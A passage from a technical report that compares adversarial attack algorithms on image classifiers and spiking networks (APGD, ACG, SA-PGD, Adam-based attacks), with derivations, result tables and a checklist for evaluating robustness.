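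The results on the remaining three networks are more believable. APGD was stronger by 1.23 points on R18_ddpm and 0.47 on XCiT-L12 for CIFAR-100, and weaker by 0.22 on WRN-70-16. Most differences in the 2020 comparison were about as small.

Doldo and colleagues make a stronger argument about computation. On R18_ddpm, APGD spent 2.92 million iterations on images it failed to fool, while PGD with cycle detection spent 0.21 million. APGD's extra 1.23 points therefore took about 14 times as many iterations on those images. APGD can't use the exact cycle test that lets PGD stop early, because its step size changes and it uses momentum. Doldo and colleagues suggest running the faster attack first and using slower ones only on the images that survive, which makes sense whichever attack is stronger.

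### The same rule with a different direction

Results from Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), an attack by Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, suggest that step size is not APGD's main weakness. ACG keeps APGD's starting step, checkpoints and halving conditions but replaces the gradient with a conjugate gradient, which combines the current gradient with the previous search direction. When each attack used five starting points, ACG fooled 63 of 64 networks on more images than APGD did. Most of the gains were below one percentage point, and the largest was 6.1 points.

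ACG and APGD both tried to raise the score of the strongest wrong class above that of the true class. The strongest wrong class changed at least once during the run for 42% of images under ACG, but for only 1.4% under APGD. Among images that ACG fooled and APGD did not, 96% ended with a different strongest wrong class. APGD also moved less at each update, partly because projection cancelled more of its movement.

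So APGD may settle on one wrong class early and then refine an attack that cannot succeed. Halving the step and returning to the best image found so far would make it less likely to switch to another class. A new starting point might help, but a single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of APGD on about three quarters of the networks.

### When the loss itself is random

APGD's rule compares losses, which is reliable if the same image always has the same loss. If a defence draws new random values at every run, the loss may rise by chance. Croce and Hein adapt APGD to random defences by averaging 20 gradients at each step. On one defence, this version with the cross-entropy loss left 30.1% robust accuracy, compared with the 52.8% reported in the defence's original paper. They did not test whether fixed steps would have done better.

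In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested a network whose internal state starts at random. They used AutoAttack's version for random defences, with 20 samples per step, and report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also ran fixed-step PGD and attacks that need no gradients from the network, a useful precaution because neither depends on APGD's halving rule.

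The Torchattacks code averages the gradients over all the samples but takes the loss from the last sample only. An attack with 20 samples per step can therefore have an accurate direction but still measure its progress with a single noisy loss value.

The following calculation is original and untested. Suppose each loss reading has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the true loss rises by the same amount at every step. The step size is then right, so APGD should keep it. At the first checkpoint, APGD does so only if the measured loss rose in at least 17 of the 22 steps.

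| True rise per step | Chance that a step counts as a rise | Average count in 22 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.0 |
| 0.5σ | 64% | 14.0 |
| σ | 76% | 16.7 |
| 2σ | 92% | 20.3 |

If the true loss rises by 0.5σ per step, it rises by 11σ over the 22 steps, and comparing the first and last readings makes this clear. APGD would usually still halve the step size, because it counts how many steps raised the loss and ignores how large the rises were.

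Noise also inflates the recorded loss of the best image. If 22 images have the same true loss, the highest of their readings is on average about 1.9σ too high. APGD then goes back to the image with that reading, which may be no better than the others. Later images have to beat the inflated record to count as an improvement, so APGD can miss a real gain, which may trigger the second condition as well.

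When noise is much larger than the real changes in the loss, APGD halves the step at almost every checkpoint. Even in the last intervals, where five rises in six steps are enough, pure noise passes the first condition only about 2% of the time. APGD then in effect follows a fixed schedule of 22 steps of 2ε, 19 of ε, 16 of ε/2 and so on. The attack can still work, because the early steps can cross the ball many times and the shorter later steps reduce the damage from wrong signs. But the step size no longer responds to progress. After iteration 80 a pixel can move only about 0.7ε further, so the attack has little room to recover if it went back to a poor image.

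Noise can also make APGD look stronger than it is. The Torchattacks code counts an image as fooled if the network misclassifies it once, and leaves it out of later restarts. Croce and Hein guard against chance misclassifications by classifying the final images five times, but an image dropped too early is still not attacked in the later restarts.

The program should cope better with noise if it averages the losses from the samples it already uses for the gradients, which needs no extra runs of the network. With 20 samples, this divides the noise by about 4.5, so a true rise of about 0.2σ per step would be as easy to detect as a rise of σ is with one reading. The program could also re-evaluate the best image with new random values before going back to it, which would remove most of the upward bias that lucky noise gives the recorded best loss.

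In a DiffPure experiment by Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, Auto-PGD became much stronger once they fixed the random seed, which fits this account. But fixing the seed makes both the gradients and the loss less noisy, so the result cannot show how much of the harm came from the halving rule. To separate the two effects, one could run Auto-PGD twice on a randomised defence, averaging gradients the same way in both runs but judging progress by single losses in one and averaged losses in the other.

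## Do momentum and per-pixel step sizes help when gradients are imprecise?

Auto-PGD uses one step size for the whole image, so a pixel whose gradient sign keeps flipping still moves more than half as far at each step as one whose gradient sign never changes. Adam, the standard method for training neural networks, gives each variable its own step size, and several attacks use versions of it. On spiking networks, an Adam-like attack called SA-PGD clearly beat Auto-PGD when the gradients came from a good surrogate, and also beat it, usually by less, when the input encoding was random. With cruder surrogates, it often did only slightly better than Auto-PGD or did worse. Wang and colleagues, who designed SA-PGD, attribute its advantage to a cap on each step, but the arithmetic makes other causes more likely.

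### How Adam scales each pixel

For every pixel, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

Adam then moves the pixel by η·m/√v. The averages m and v both start at zero, so Adam rescales them in the early steps to correct their bias towards zero. A tiny constant added to √v prevents division by zero.

If a pixel's gradient stays at 1, m and v are both 1 and the pixel moves by η, as in a sign step. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1, v is still 1, but with β₁ = 0.8 the average m settles at ±0.11, so the pixel moves by only 0.11η. MI-FGSM with the same momentum takes the sign of m, so it would move the pixel back and forth by the full η.

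Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, rewrote the Adam step as a sign step with a shortening factor:

m/√v = sign(m) / √(1 + (v − m²)/m²).

The difference v − m² estimates the variance of the gradient, so the step gets shorter as the noise grows relative to the gradient. They also worked out the best factor γ by which to multiply a noisy sign. If the sign is right with probability ρ, the expected squared distance between the scaled sign and the true sign is γ² − 2γ(2ρ − 1) + 1, which is lowest at γ = 2ρ − 1. A noisy pixel has this same weight in the earlier bound on the expected gain of a step. For Gaussian noise, Adam's factor is close to 2ρ − 1.

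| Noise divided by gradient | Best factor, 2ρ − 1 | Adam's factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.997 | 0.949 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.447 |
| 4 | 0.197 | 0.243 |
| 7 | 0.114 | 0.141 |

The table assumes that Adam uses the true gradient and the true noise. In practice, Adam estimates both from recent iterations, which works only if they stay roughly constant over those iterations. They may not in an attack that starts with steps of 2ε.

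Shorter steps for noisy pixels also reduce how far those pixels drift from the edge of the L-infinity ball. In the earlier one-pixel model, a pixel whose gradient sign is wrong 40% of the time stays two steps from the edge on average. With steps a quarter as long, the average distance falls to half an ordinary step, but the pixel needs about four times as many iterations to get that close.

Adam's scaling does not protect against bias. If a surrogate always gives a pixel's gradient the same wrong sign and a constant size, v equals m² and the pixel takes full-length steps to the wrong edge, even though the best scaling factor would be −1. Random noise makes v − m² larger, but so do changes in the gradient as the image moves, even in a deterministic network. Adam therefore also shortens the steps of a pixel that is jumping back and forth across a ridge.

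It may not matter much which pixel gets which factor. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) tested two altered versions of Adam for training networks. One shuffled the factors at random among the weights, and the other replaced them all with their average. Both did about as well as ordinary Adam. In *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rounded a rescaled form of (v − m²)/m² to one of 16 levels while training language models, and performance hardly changed. These results concern weights rather than pixels, but they suggest that much of the benefit of an Adam-like attack could come from momentum and a shorter step overall. Shuffling the factors among pixels would test this with little compute.

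### SA-PGD, equation by equation

SA-PGD, short for Stable Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent, appeared at the 2026 CVPR conference in the same paper as ASSG, the adaptive surrogate. Each iteration k computes

m(k) = 0.5·m(k−1) + g(k)/‖g(k)‖₁

v(k) = 0.8·v(k−1) + g(k)²/‖g(k)²‖₁

t(k) = clip( η(k)·m(k)/(√v(k) + ξ), −η(k), η(k) )

x(k+1) = Π[ x(k) + t(k) ].

Here ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries. The squares, roots and divisions apply to each pixel separately.

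The first line is MI-FGSM's momentum with a short memory. The second line keeps a similar running total of the squared gradients. Dividing by the norms gives every iteration the same overall weight, so one iteration with unusually large gradients cannot dominate the totals. The third line divides the momentum by the recent gradient size, as Adam does, and then caps each pixel's move at η. The constant ξ only prevents division by zero, and the last line is the usual projection.

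SA-PGD's step size η(k) starts at 2ε and follows Auto-PGD's halving schedule. Auto-PGD takes the sign of each gradient and then mixes the resulting moves, so a pixel's large gradients count no more than its small ones. SA-PGD instead adds up the gradients first, which preserves more of the difference in their sizes.

### The first step by hand

At the first iteration the running totals contain only the current gradient. For pixel i, m is gᵢ/‖g‖₁ and √v is |gᵢ|/‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean norm. Ignoring ξ, the step before the cap is

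η·sign(gᵢ)·‖g‖₂/‖g‖₁.

The size of gᵢ cancels, so every pixel moves the same distance. For a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 gradient entries follow a bell curve, the ratio of the norms is √(π/2)/√3072, or about 0.023. With a radius ε of eight levels and η = 2ε, each pixel would move about 0.36 levels.

An attack with such short steps could still work on CIFAR-10, where a pixel with a steady gradient would move about 0.96ε in the 22 iterations before the first checkpoint. But the steps get shorter relative to η as images get larger. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the first step would be about 0.003η, and a pixel would not get from its original value to the ε limit in 100 iterations even if η never halved.

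With the equations as printed, the cap would almost never limit the step. By this report's own calculation, the uncapped step cannot exceed 1.21η times the largest ratio ‖g‖₂/‖g‖₁ seen so far. It could reach η only if a single pixel held more than two thirds of the total absolute gradient at some iteration.

The result is very different if the norms are averages over the pixels rather than sums. The ratio is then the root-mean-square gradient divided by the mean absolute gradient, which is never below 1 and is about 1.25 if the gradient values follow a bell curve. The cap therefore cuts the first step to exactly η for every pixel, so SA-PGD begins with an ordinary sign step.

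The next table shows each attack's eventual step length, as a share of η, for a pixel that is away from its limits and has a gradient of constant size. Adam-PGD is the plain Adam attack that Wang and colleagues built for comparison.

| Attack | Sign stays the same | Sign alternates |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, with β below 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Auto-PGD | 1 | 0.6 |
| Adam-PGD | 1 | 0.11 |
| SA-PGD, norms as sums | 0.020 | 0.007 |
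| SA-PGD, norms as averages | 1 | 0.37 |

The latest version of the paper still prints the norms as sums. The experiments seem more likely to have used averages, because with sums the cap meant to restrain large updates would never take effect. The MDCS formula described earlier had a similar scaling problem. Anyone reusing SA-PGD should check the normalisation in the released code, since the two readings give first steps that differ by a factor of 44.

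### Results on spiking networks

The main comparison used 100 iterations and a radius of 8/255. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using gradients from ASSG, SA-PGD had a success rate of 88.44%, compared with 84.06% for Auto-PGD. If these rates count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, robust accuracy was about 9.1% under SA-PGD and 12.5% under Auto-PGD.

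Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other ways of estimating the gradient. They attacked 12 networks that took pixel values or event-camera frames directly as input, covering four kinds of adversarial training on each of three datasets. They also attacked one CIFAR-10 network and one CIFAR-100 network that used random Poisson encoding. The table shows how many percentage points SA-PGD added to Auto-PGD's success rate.

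| Gradient estimator | Direct input: networks with a gain | Direct input: range of changes | Poisson, CIFAR-10 | Poisson, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSG | 12 of 12 | +0.60 to +4.95 | +2.14 | +0.51 |
| HART | 9 of 12 | −0.80 to +2.51 | +1.72 | +0.51 |
| RGA | 8 of 12 | −1.90 to +1.40 | +4.20 | +1.76 |
| BPTR | 8 of 12 | −1.00 to +0.86 | +2.98 | +1.13 |
| Training surrogate | 2 of 12 | −0.90 to +0.18 | +1.09 | +0.53 |
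| PDSG | 0 of 12 | −1.40 to −0.21 | +0.80 | +0.25 |

RGA, by Bu and colleagues, and BPTR, an earlier method, both use firing rates. HART combines firing rates with spike timing. PDSG, by Lun and colleagues, adjusts the surrogate to the spread of membrane potentials across a batch of images.

On the first CIFAR-10 network, replacing the training surrogate with ASSG added 8.7 points under Auto-PGD. Replacing Auto-PGD with SA-PGD while keeping the training surrogate subtracted 0.3 points. Making both changes added 13.1 points, so the better step rule helped only when the gradients were also better.

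Many of the changes in the table are below one percentage point, and Wang and colleagues report no error bars. The weak result for the training surrogate also depends on the network. SA-PGD gained 0.12 to 1.22 points with the training surrogate in each of eight further tests with direct input, which used other neuron models or more time steps.

Wang and colleagues tuned ASSG's bound A for each model, which is legitimate when measuring robustness but gives ASSG a further advantage in a comparison with the other estimators. The tuning should affect the comparison between SA-PGD and Auto-PGD less, since both used ASSG with A tuned in the same way.

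Tuning the surrogate can matter more than choosing the step rule. When Wang and colleagues searched for the best fixed sharpness of an arctangent surrogate, SA-PGD succeeded on 84.04% of images against the first network, compared with 75.11% using the surrogate used in training.

### Does the split between noise and bias explain the pattern?

Averaging reduces only random error, so SA-PGD should help most when the gradients are noisy. The Poisson results partly support this, since SA-PGD brought gains with all six estimators on both datasets.

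The likely reason is that SA-PGD averages gradients before taking their sign, while Auto-PGD averages afterwards. The Poisson tests used EOT to average ten gradients at each step. For a pixel with noise four times its gradient, this average still has the wrong sign about 21% of the time. SA-PGD's momentum lowers this to about 9% if the true gradient stays constant. Auto-PGD's momentum helps less because taking the sign has already discarded the sizes of the gradients.

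The losses with PDSG also fit, because with direct input its error has no random part to average away.

But random noise cannot explain SA-PGD's largest gains, which came with ASSG and direct input. For networks with standard adversarial training, SA-PGD gained more with direct input than with Poisson encoding on both CIFAR datasets when it used ASSG or HART. With the other four estimators, it gained more with Poisson encoding. Encoding was not the only difference between the tests, because the Poisson runs took 50 iterations instead of 100.

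A plausible explanation is that a deterministic gradient can still change sharply as the attack moves from one image to the next. Wang and colleagues describe the loss of spiking networks as highly non-smooth. If the errors at successive images point in different directions, momentum averages them out much as it does random noise. Recomputing the gradient at a single image would not help, because the result would be the same. ASSG often uses sharp surrogates, which may follow the real loss more closely but change faster as the image moves. The cruder estimators may have errors that stay the same along the whole path, which momentum would not average out.

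Measuring how often the gradient's sign flips at each pixel between iterations would test this explanation. If it is right, ASSG should show more flips than PDSG with direct input, and SA-PGD should help most on networks where flips are common. Overshooting and inaccurate gradients both cause flips, so the flip rate alone would not distinguish them. Repeating the measurement with much smaller steps would help, because smaller steps reduce overshooting but do not change the gradient's bias at each image.

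### Does the cap make the difference?

Wang and colleagues also compared five attacks, all using ASSG, at several iteration counts up to 1,000. PGD and MI-FGSM were clearly the weakest. Adam-PGD beat Auto-PGD in short runs but fell behind it in long ones, and SA-PGD had the highest success rate at every length. Success rates were still rising slightly after 1,000 iterations, so even the strongest attack had probably not found every adversarial example. The supplement's list of settings omits the step sizes for PGD and MI-FGSM, which makes their weak results harder to interpret.

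Wang and colleagues built Adam-PGD to isolate the effect of the cap. They suggest that without a cap, its updates may go too far outside the allowed region and make the attack unstable in later stages. But Adam-PGD differs from the capped attack in four other ways, although both use Auto-PGD's schedule.

| | Adam-PGD | SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients entering the averages | raw | divided by a norm at each iteration |
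| Decay factor for momentum | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Decay factor for squared gradients | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Correction for starting at zero | yes | no |
| Cap on each pixel's move | none | η |

Adam's formula already limits the size of its steps. Zhou and colleagues prove that v is at least m² for every sequence of gradients only if the two decay factors are equal, in which case a step never exceeds η. With unequal factors, a step can exceed η. *Convergence of Steepest Descent and Adam under Non-Uniform Smoothness* (2026) gives a limit of η√((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂)) when β₁ is no larger than β₂, which is about 1.41η for Adam-PGD's factors.

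An original calculation with the exact weights lowers the limit to 1.18η, which a pixel approaches only if its gradient keeps growing by about an eighth at every iteration. A cap at η would therefore shorten Adam-PGD's moves by at most 15%. If the schedule has cut η to ε/64 late in a run, an uncapped move exceeds the cap by less than 0.003ε, and projection still returns the image to the ball. An excess that small is unlikely to make the attack unstable.

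The cap is also a poor explanation for SA-PGD's own strength. It almost never takes effect if the norms are sums. If they are averages, it mainly limits the steps of pixels with steady gradients, and when gradient values have a bell-shaped distribution, it reduces the step size those pixels settle at from 1.12η to η.

The normalisation may matter more. Suppose a pixel's gradient has been 1 for many iterations, and then every gradient in the image falls to a tenth of its size without changing sign. Ten iterations later, Adam-PGD moves the pixel by only about 0.33η, because v still includes the old, large gradients. SA-PGD divides the gradient by its norm at each iteration, so the fall does not affect it.

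The decay factors could also contribute. Adam-PGD's momentum averages about nine gradients with a mean age of four steps, while SA-PGD's averages about three with a mean age of one. On a loss that changes quickly, the older gradients may point the wrong way. Adam-PGD also shrinks steps much more than SA-PGD does for pixels whose gradients keep changing sign. Late in a long run, when η is already small, some of its pixels may hardly move, and Adam-PGD would then fall behind because its steps are too short.

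SA-PGD beat Adam-PGD in the published comparison, but the two were compared only as complete methods, with one choice of decay factors for each. Finding the cause of the difference would require adding the cap to Adam-PGD, removing it from SA-PGD, and matching the normalisation and decay factors one at a time.

Wang and colleagues give no convergence proof for SA-PGD. The proofs for AdaMI and MDCS do not apply to it, because they assume a concave loss and a momentum factor that shrinks to zero, while SA-PGD's factor stays at 0.5. The nearest result, by Balles and Hennig, shows that a fixed step size can converge if each variable's gradient is multiplied by the ideal noise-dependent factor. It assumes that these factors are known exactly, that the gradients are unbiased and that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Their method also uses the gradient itself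 rather than Adam's normalised step.

Momentum removes one obstacle to convergence. In the smooth counterexample of Karimireddy and colleagues, sign steps fail because they treat gradient entries of 3 and −1 as equally large. A running total keeps the difference in size. By an original estimate, SA-PGD's update at the starting point would move both variables towards the minimum on average. Momentum is less reliable in the earlier example of lopsided noise, where a rare gradient of 4 has the correct sign but also enlarges v, which shrinks the step when the direction is right.

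### Adam-based attacks on ordinary networks

Attacks used Adam well before SA-PGD. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) cites papers from 2018 and 2019 for its use in place of the sign step. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports that Adam consistently gave a stronger attack than the sign of the gradient. Most of that paper's attacks used a step size of 0.1 for 100 iterations, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. Decreasing the step size helped especially when the network obscured its gradients. The paper mentions these results only briefly in describing its test set-up, and gives no figures that separate Adam's effect from the schedule's.

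*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* reported the opposite result in a larger comparison. It tested Adam against sign steps on three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks, with eight attack variants and 100 iterations each. Robust accuracy was higher under Adam in all 48 comparisons, by 0.64 to 6.47 points. With the cross-entropy loss on one CIFAR-10 network, for example, it was 72.26% under Adam and 70.65% under sign steps.

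The Adam attack also differed in writing the change to the image as ε·tanh(w) and adjusting w with a step size of 0.05. Because tanh flattens near its limits, a pixel approaches the edge of the ball slowly. If w starts at zero and moves by 0.05 in the same direction each iteration, the change to the pixel reaches 0.76ε after 20 iterations and 0.99ε only after 53. Sign steps with clipping can reach the edge exactly in far fewer. The 48 results are therefore strong evidence against this Adam attack, but they do not show that Adam's scaling is worse when the attack works directly on pixels.

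None of these tests was designed to compare the methods under random gradient noise. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Adam with very noisy gradients but doesn't compare it with sign steps. The attack tries to make DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes images of pages, produce the wrong text. The attacker sees only the transcription and has to estimate gradients from changes in it.

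At each iteration, the program draws four random directions and shifts every pixel slightly forwards and backwards along each. It measures how similar each resulting transcription is to the original and combines the differences into a gradient estimate. It then takes an Adam step and applies the projection. Each iteration takes eight queries to estimate the gradient and one to check the new image, so 20 iterations take 181 queries, including one for the first transcription.

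Sun and colleagues count an attack as successful if the similarity falls to 0.05 or below. In a pilot at a radius of 8/255, none of the attacks on the nine pages succeeded. A demonstration page outside the pilot came close, at 0.057, when the model fell into a loop and its output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411. Sun and colleagues say that Adam greatly stabilises the search under noisy estimates, but the pilot does not test this.

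The number of directions may be a bigger problem than the update rule. For an image with three million pixel values and a roughly bell-shaped gradient, each estimated sign has about a 50.05% chance of being right, according to an original calculation. A step that follows these signs achieves only about 0.1% of the possible linear gain. Even if the gradient stayed constant and the attack averaged the estimates from all 20 iterations, the share would rise only to about 0.5%.

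Adam's first step has the same length for every pixel, as a sign step does. With the step size of 0.03 used here, it moves each pixel almost to the edge of the ball in a nearly random direction. Later steps shrink to about a quarter of that length on average, because the noisy gradients largely cancel in m but not in v. Shorter steps limit the damage but do not make the signs more accurate. The attack needs more queries to do that. The share of the linear gain grows with the square root of the number of directions, so raising it tenfold takes about 100 times as many queries.

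## How should these attacks be run to measure a network's robustness?

An evaluator can start with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and then try other attacks on the images the network still classifies correctly. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the extra attacks usually lower robust accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. On networks with random, biased or vanishing gradients, they can lower it much more, so the evaluator has to check that the attack is working.

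### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, for 100 iterations on each of the nine likeliest wrong classes.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction instead of the highest loss inside the ball. It also tries nine wrong classes.
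- Square Attack, a random search that changes patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 evaluations of the network and no gradients.

The targeted loss for a chosen wrong class t is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2),

with the logits sorted as in the DLR loss. Trying the wrong classes one at a time prevents the attack from settling on a single one too early, which seems to be a weakness of untargeted Auto-PGD. On one CIFAR-10 network, the untargeted DLR attack with five starting points left 48.41% robust accuracy, and the nine targeted runs left 35.93%.

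The table shows robust accuracy for five CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, at a radius of about 8/255.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al. | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Pang et al. | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan et al. | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
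| Xiao et al. | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |

On the Carmon network, the targeted attack alone would have been enough. On the Pang network, running only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would have given a robust accuracy of 89.48% instead of zero. FAB did not fool the Xiao network on any image, while Square Attack did better than all the gradient-based attacks. On the Wang and Zhang network, the four attacks together lowered accuracy about two points further than the best single attack, because they succeeded on different images.

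Croce and Hein used AutoAttack in 2020 to re-test more than 50 published models. Of the 49 without randomness, 48 had lower robust accuracy than the published figure. The drop was more than ten points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

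For randomised defences, Croce and Hein left out FAB because the images it produces lie almost on the decision boundary, where a small random variation can undo the attack. They also modified Square Attack to accept a change only if it improved the average loss over 20 runs. Robust accuracy was below the published figure in all nine tests, and more than ten points below it in seven of them.

They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

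### The leading results on RobustBench

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test but ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has reached. In a copy of its CIFAR-10 leaderboard from April 2026, the top network was a WideResNet-94-16 from a 2024 paper, with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy.

The network in second place shows that a standard attack can overestimate robustness. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to an adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 75.28%, 1.57 points above the top network's. Auto-PGD with BPDA lowered the figure to 73.10%, 0.61 points below the top network's.

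The ImageNet figures here are older. In 2025, *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* reported AutoAttack results for 11 of the leading RobustBench networks, at a radius of 4/255. The highest robust accuracy was 58.31%, for a mixture of classifiers with 81.10% clean accuracy. A Swin-L network was next, at 57.26%. These figures are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because the radius is half as large and there are 1,000 classes instead of ten.

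### Faster and stronger alternatives

AutoAttack is slow on large networks. Pan, Wu and colleagues report in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* that it needed 114.6 and 177.0 hours on one graphics processor to test what were then the top two CIFAR-10 networks. Several newer methods are designed to match its strength with less computation.

The million-scale paper (CVPR 2025) introduced the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), which changes the loss to p_max − p_y, the probability of the likeliest wrong class minus that of the true class. This is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. PMA takes 25 sign steps using one term of the loss, then 75 using both terms. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and falls to almost zero on a cosine schedule. Because the loss depends on softmax probabilities, its gradient can vanish on an extremely confident network, as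 the gradient of cross-entropy does.

An attack that Pan and colleagues presented at the 2025 AAAI conference temporarily lets the image leave the L-infinity ball. It takes 150 steps, starting with a step size of ε/2 and halving it every 30 steps. For the first ten steps of each 30, the limit is ε plus the current step size, so at first pixels can change by up to 1.5ε. Later in each block, a single step pulls the image inside a smaller ball, which acts as a partial restart. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the true limit and checks whether that copy fools the network.

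Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, look for the smallest successful change to each image, which gives robust accuracy at every radius from one set of runs. One of their attacks, APGD_min, is a version of Auto-PGD that shrinks the radius after each success and grows it after each failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, and checkpoints can still halve the step size. The researchers used 17 networks to choose a combination of attacks, then tested it on 13 others.

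The table compares the three approaches with AutoAttack under an L-infinity limit. A pass is one forward or backward run through the network.

| Method | Robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PMA | Within 0.37 points on all 29 networks | 718 seconds on one network, against 22,328 |
| PMA and targeted Auto-PGD | 0.02 to 0.15 points lower on all 29 | A quarter of AutoAttack's time |
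| Constraint relaxation | Lower on 95 of 105 networks | 1/38 of the forward passes and 1/16 of the backward passes |
| Minimum-norm ensemble | Equal or lower on 5 of 13 networks at the standard radius | Up to 12,000 passes per image, against 192 to 6,691 |

The minimum-norm ensemble does better when judged over all radii, matching or beating AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks. The tests used 1,000 images per network, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points is one image.

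Al-Najjar and Jelasity presented an improvement to Auto-PGD that needs little extra computation at the ESANN conference in April 2026. They use cross-entropy for the first gradient and the DLR loss for all the others. Because Auto-PGD's first step is long, the first gradient determines where the search begins. On one CIFAR-10 network, this change lowered robust accuracy from 68.23% to 67.67%. A further version starts with a few steps that push the image away from an unlikely class. It reached 67.44% in 275 seconds, while targeted Auto-PGD took 1,938 seconds to reach 67.29%.

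In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) reduce the computation needed for each step. They observed that late in an attack, a network's internal values change little between steps, so their program reuses earlier results wherever the change is small. This makes the gradients approximate, so an evaluator who uses this shortcut should repeat the attack with exact gradients on the images that the network still classifies correctly.

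The million-scale paper ran 17 attacks on ten CIFAR-10 networks and counted an image as misclassified if any attack succeeded. The resulting robust accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than AutoAttack's on nine of the networks and 0.99 points lower on the tenth, a mixture of classifiers. AutoAttack's figures for the nine therefore seem close to the best that current attacks can do. But all the newer methods described here depend on gradients, so they lack the protection that Square Attack gives against misleading gradients. Scionis and colleagues say that their ensemble does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients.

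The choice of images can matter far more than the choice of attack. The same paper collected a million captioned images from the web and tested five leading ImageNet networks on them. The images had no ImageNet labels, so an attack succeeded if it changed the network's own prediction. On ImageNet's test images, more than 59% of predictions stayed the same under PMA, but on the web images fewer than 19% did. This drop probably has more to do with the kind of images than with how many there were, since many web photographs may not fit any ImageNet class, and a network's guesses about those should be easy to change. A random sample of 10,000 web images would have been enough to find the drop, because its sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points.

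### How to check that an attack is working

Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for evaluating defences in 2019. According to Scionis and colleagues, these include testing several radii and adapting the attack to the defence. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines sometimes overestimated robustness, so it is worth also running a fixed set of attacks.

The checks below each target a failure described earlier.

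| Check | Warning sign | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Try step sizes from ε/10 to 2ε | The success rate changes a lot | Steps too short to reach the edge or too long to settle |
| Double the number of iterations | The success rate keeps rising | The attack stops too early |
| Plot the loss for individual images | The curve is flat or keeps alternating | A vanished gradient or a repeated overshoot |
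| Restart from random points | Later runs fool the network on new images | Runs end at poor local peaks |
| Recompute the gradient at one point | The signs disagree | Random noise |
| Run a gradient-free attack | It succeeds where PGD failed | Biased or vanished gradients |

For a deterministic network, the evaluator can count an image as successfully attacked if any of these runs fools the network, so they don't need to choose one step size for the whole test set.

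Each restart should run for the full number of iterations. In the PMA paper, splitting 100 iterations among five starting points weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network from 67.72% to 68.18%.

The loss plots should show individual images because an average over many images can hide oscillation. If half the images are at a high point of their cycle while the other half are at a low point, the average looks steady.

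Repeated gradients also give a rough estimate of how reliable the signs are. If a pixel's sign is right with probability ρ, two independent estimates agree with probability

A = ρ² + (1 − ρ)², which gives (2ρ − 1)² = 2A − 1.

Agreement of 58%, for example, means that |2ρ − 1| = 0.4. The sign is then right either 70% or 30% of the time, and we can't determine which from agreement alone. A deterministic network always gives 100% agreement, even if its gradient is badly biased.

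A gradient-free attack can help detect poor gradients, but it can't rule them out. If Square Attack succeeds on many images that survived PGD, the gradients are suspect. They may still be poor if it doesn't, because Square Attack is usually the weaker attack. On the Carmon network, it left robust accuracy about seven points higher than targeted Auto-PGD did.

Another simple test is to run the attack with a very large radius. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives that grey image a single label, so its true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. If accuracy under PGD is higher than 10%, the attack is failing.

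### An invented evaluation of a random defence

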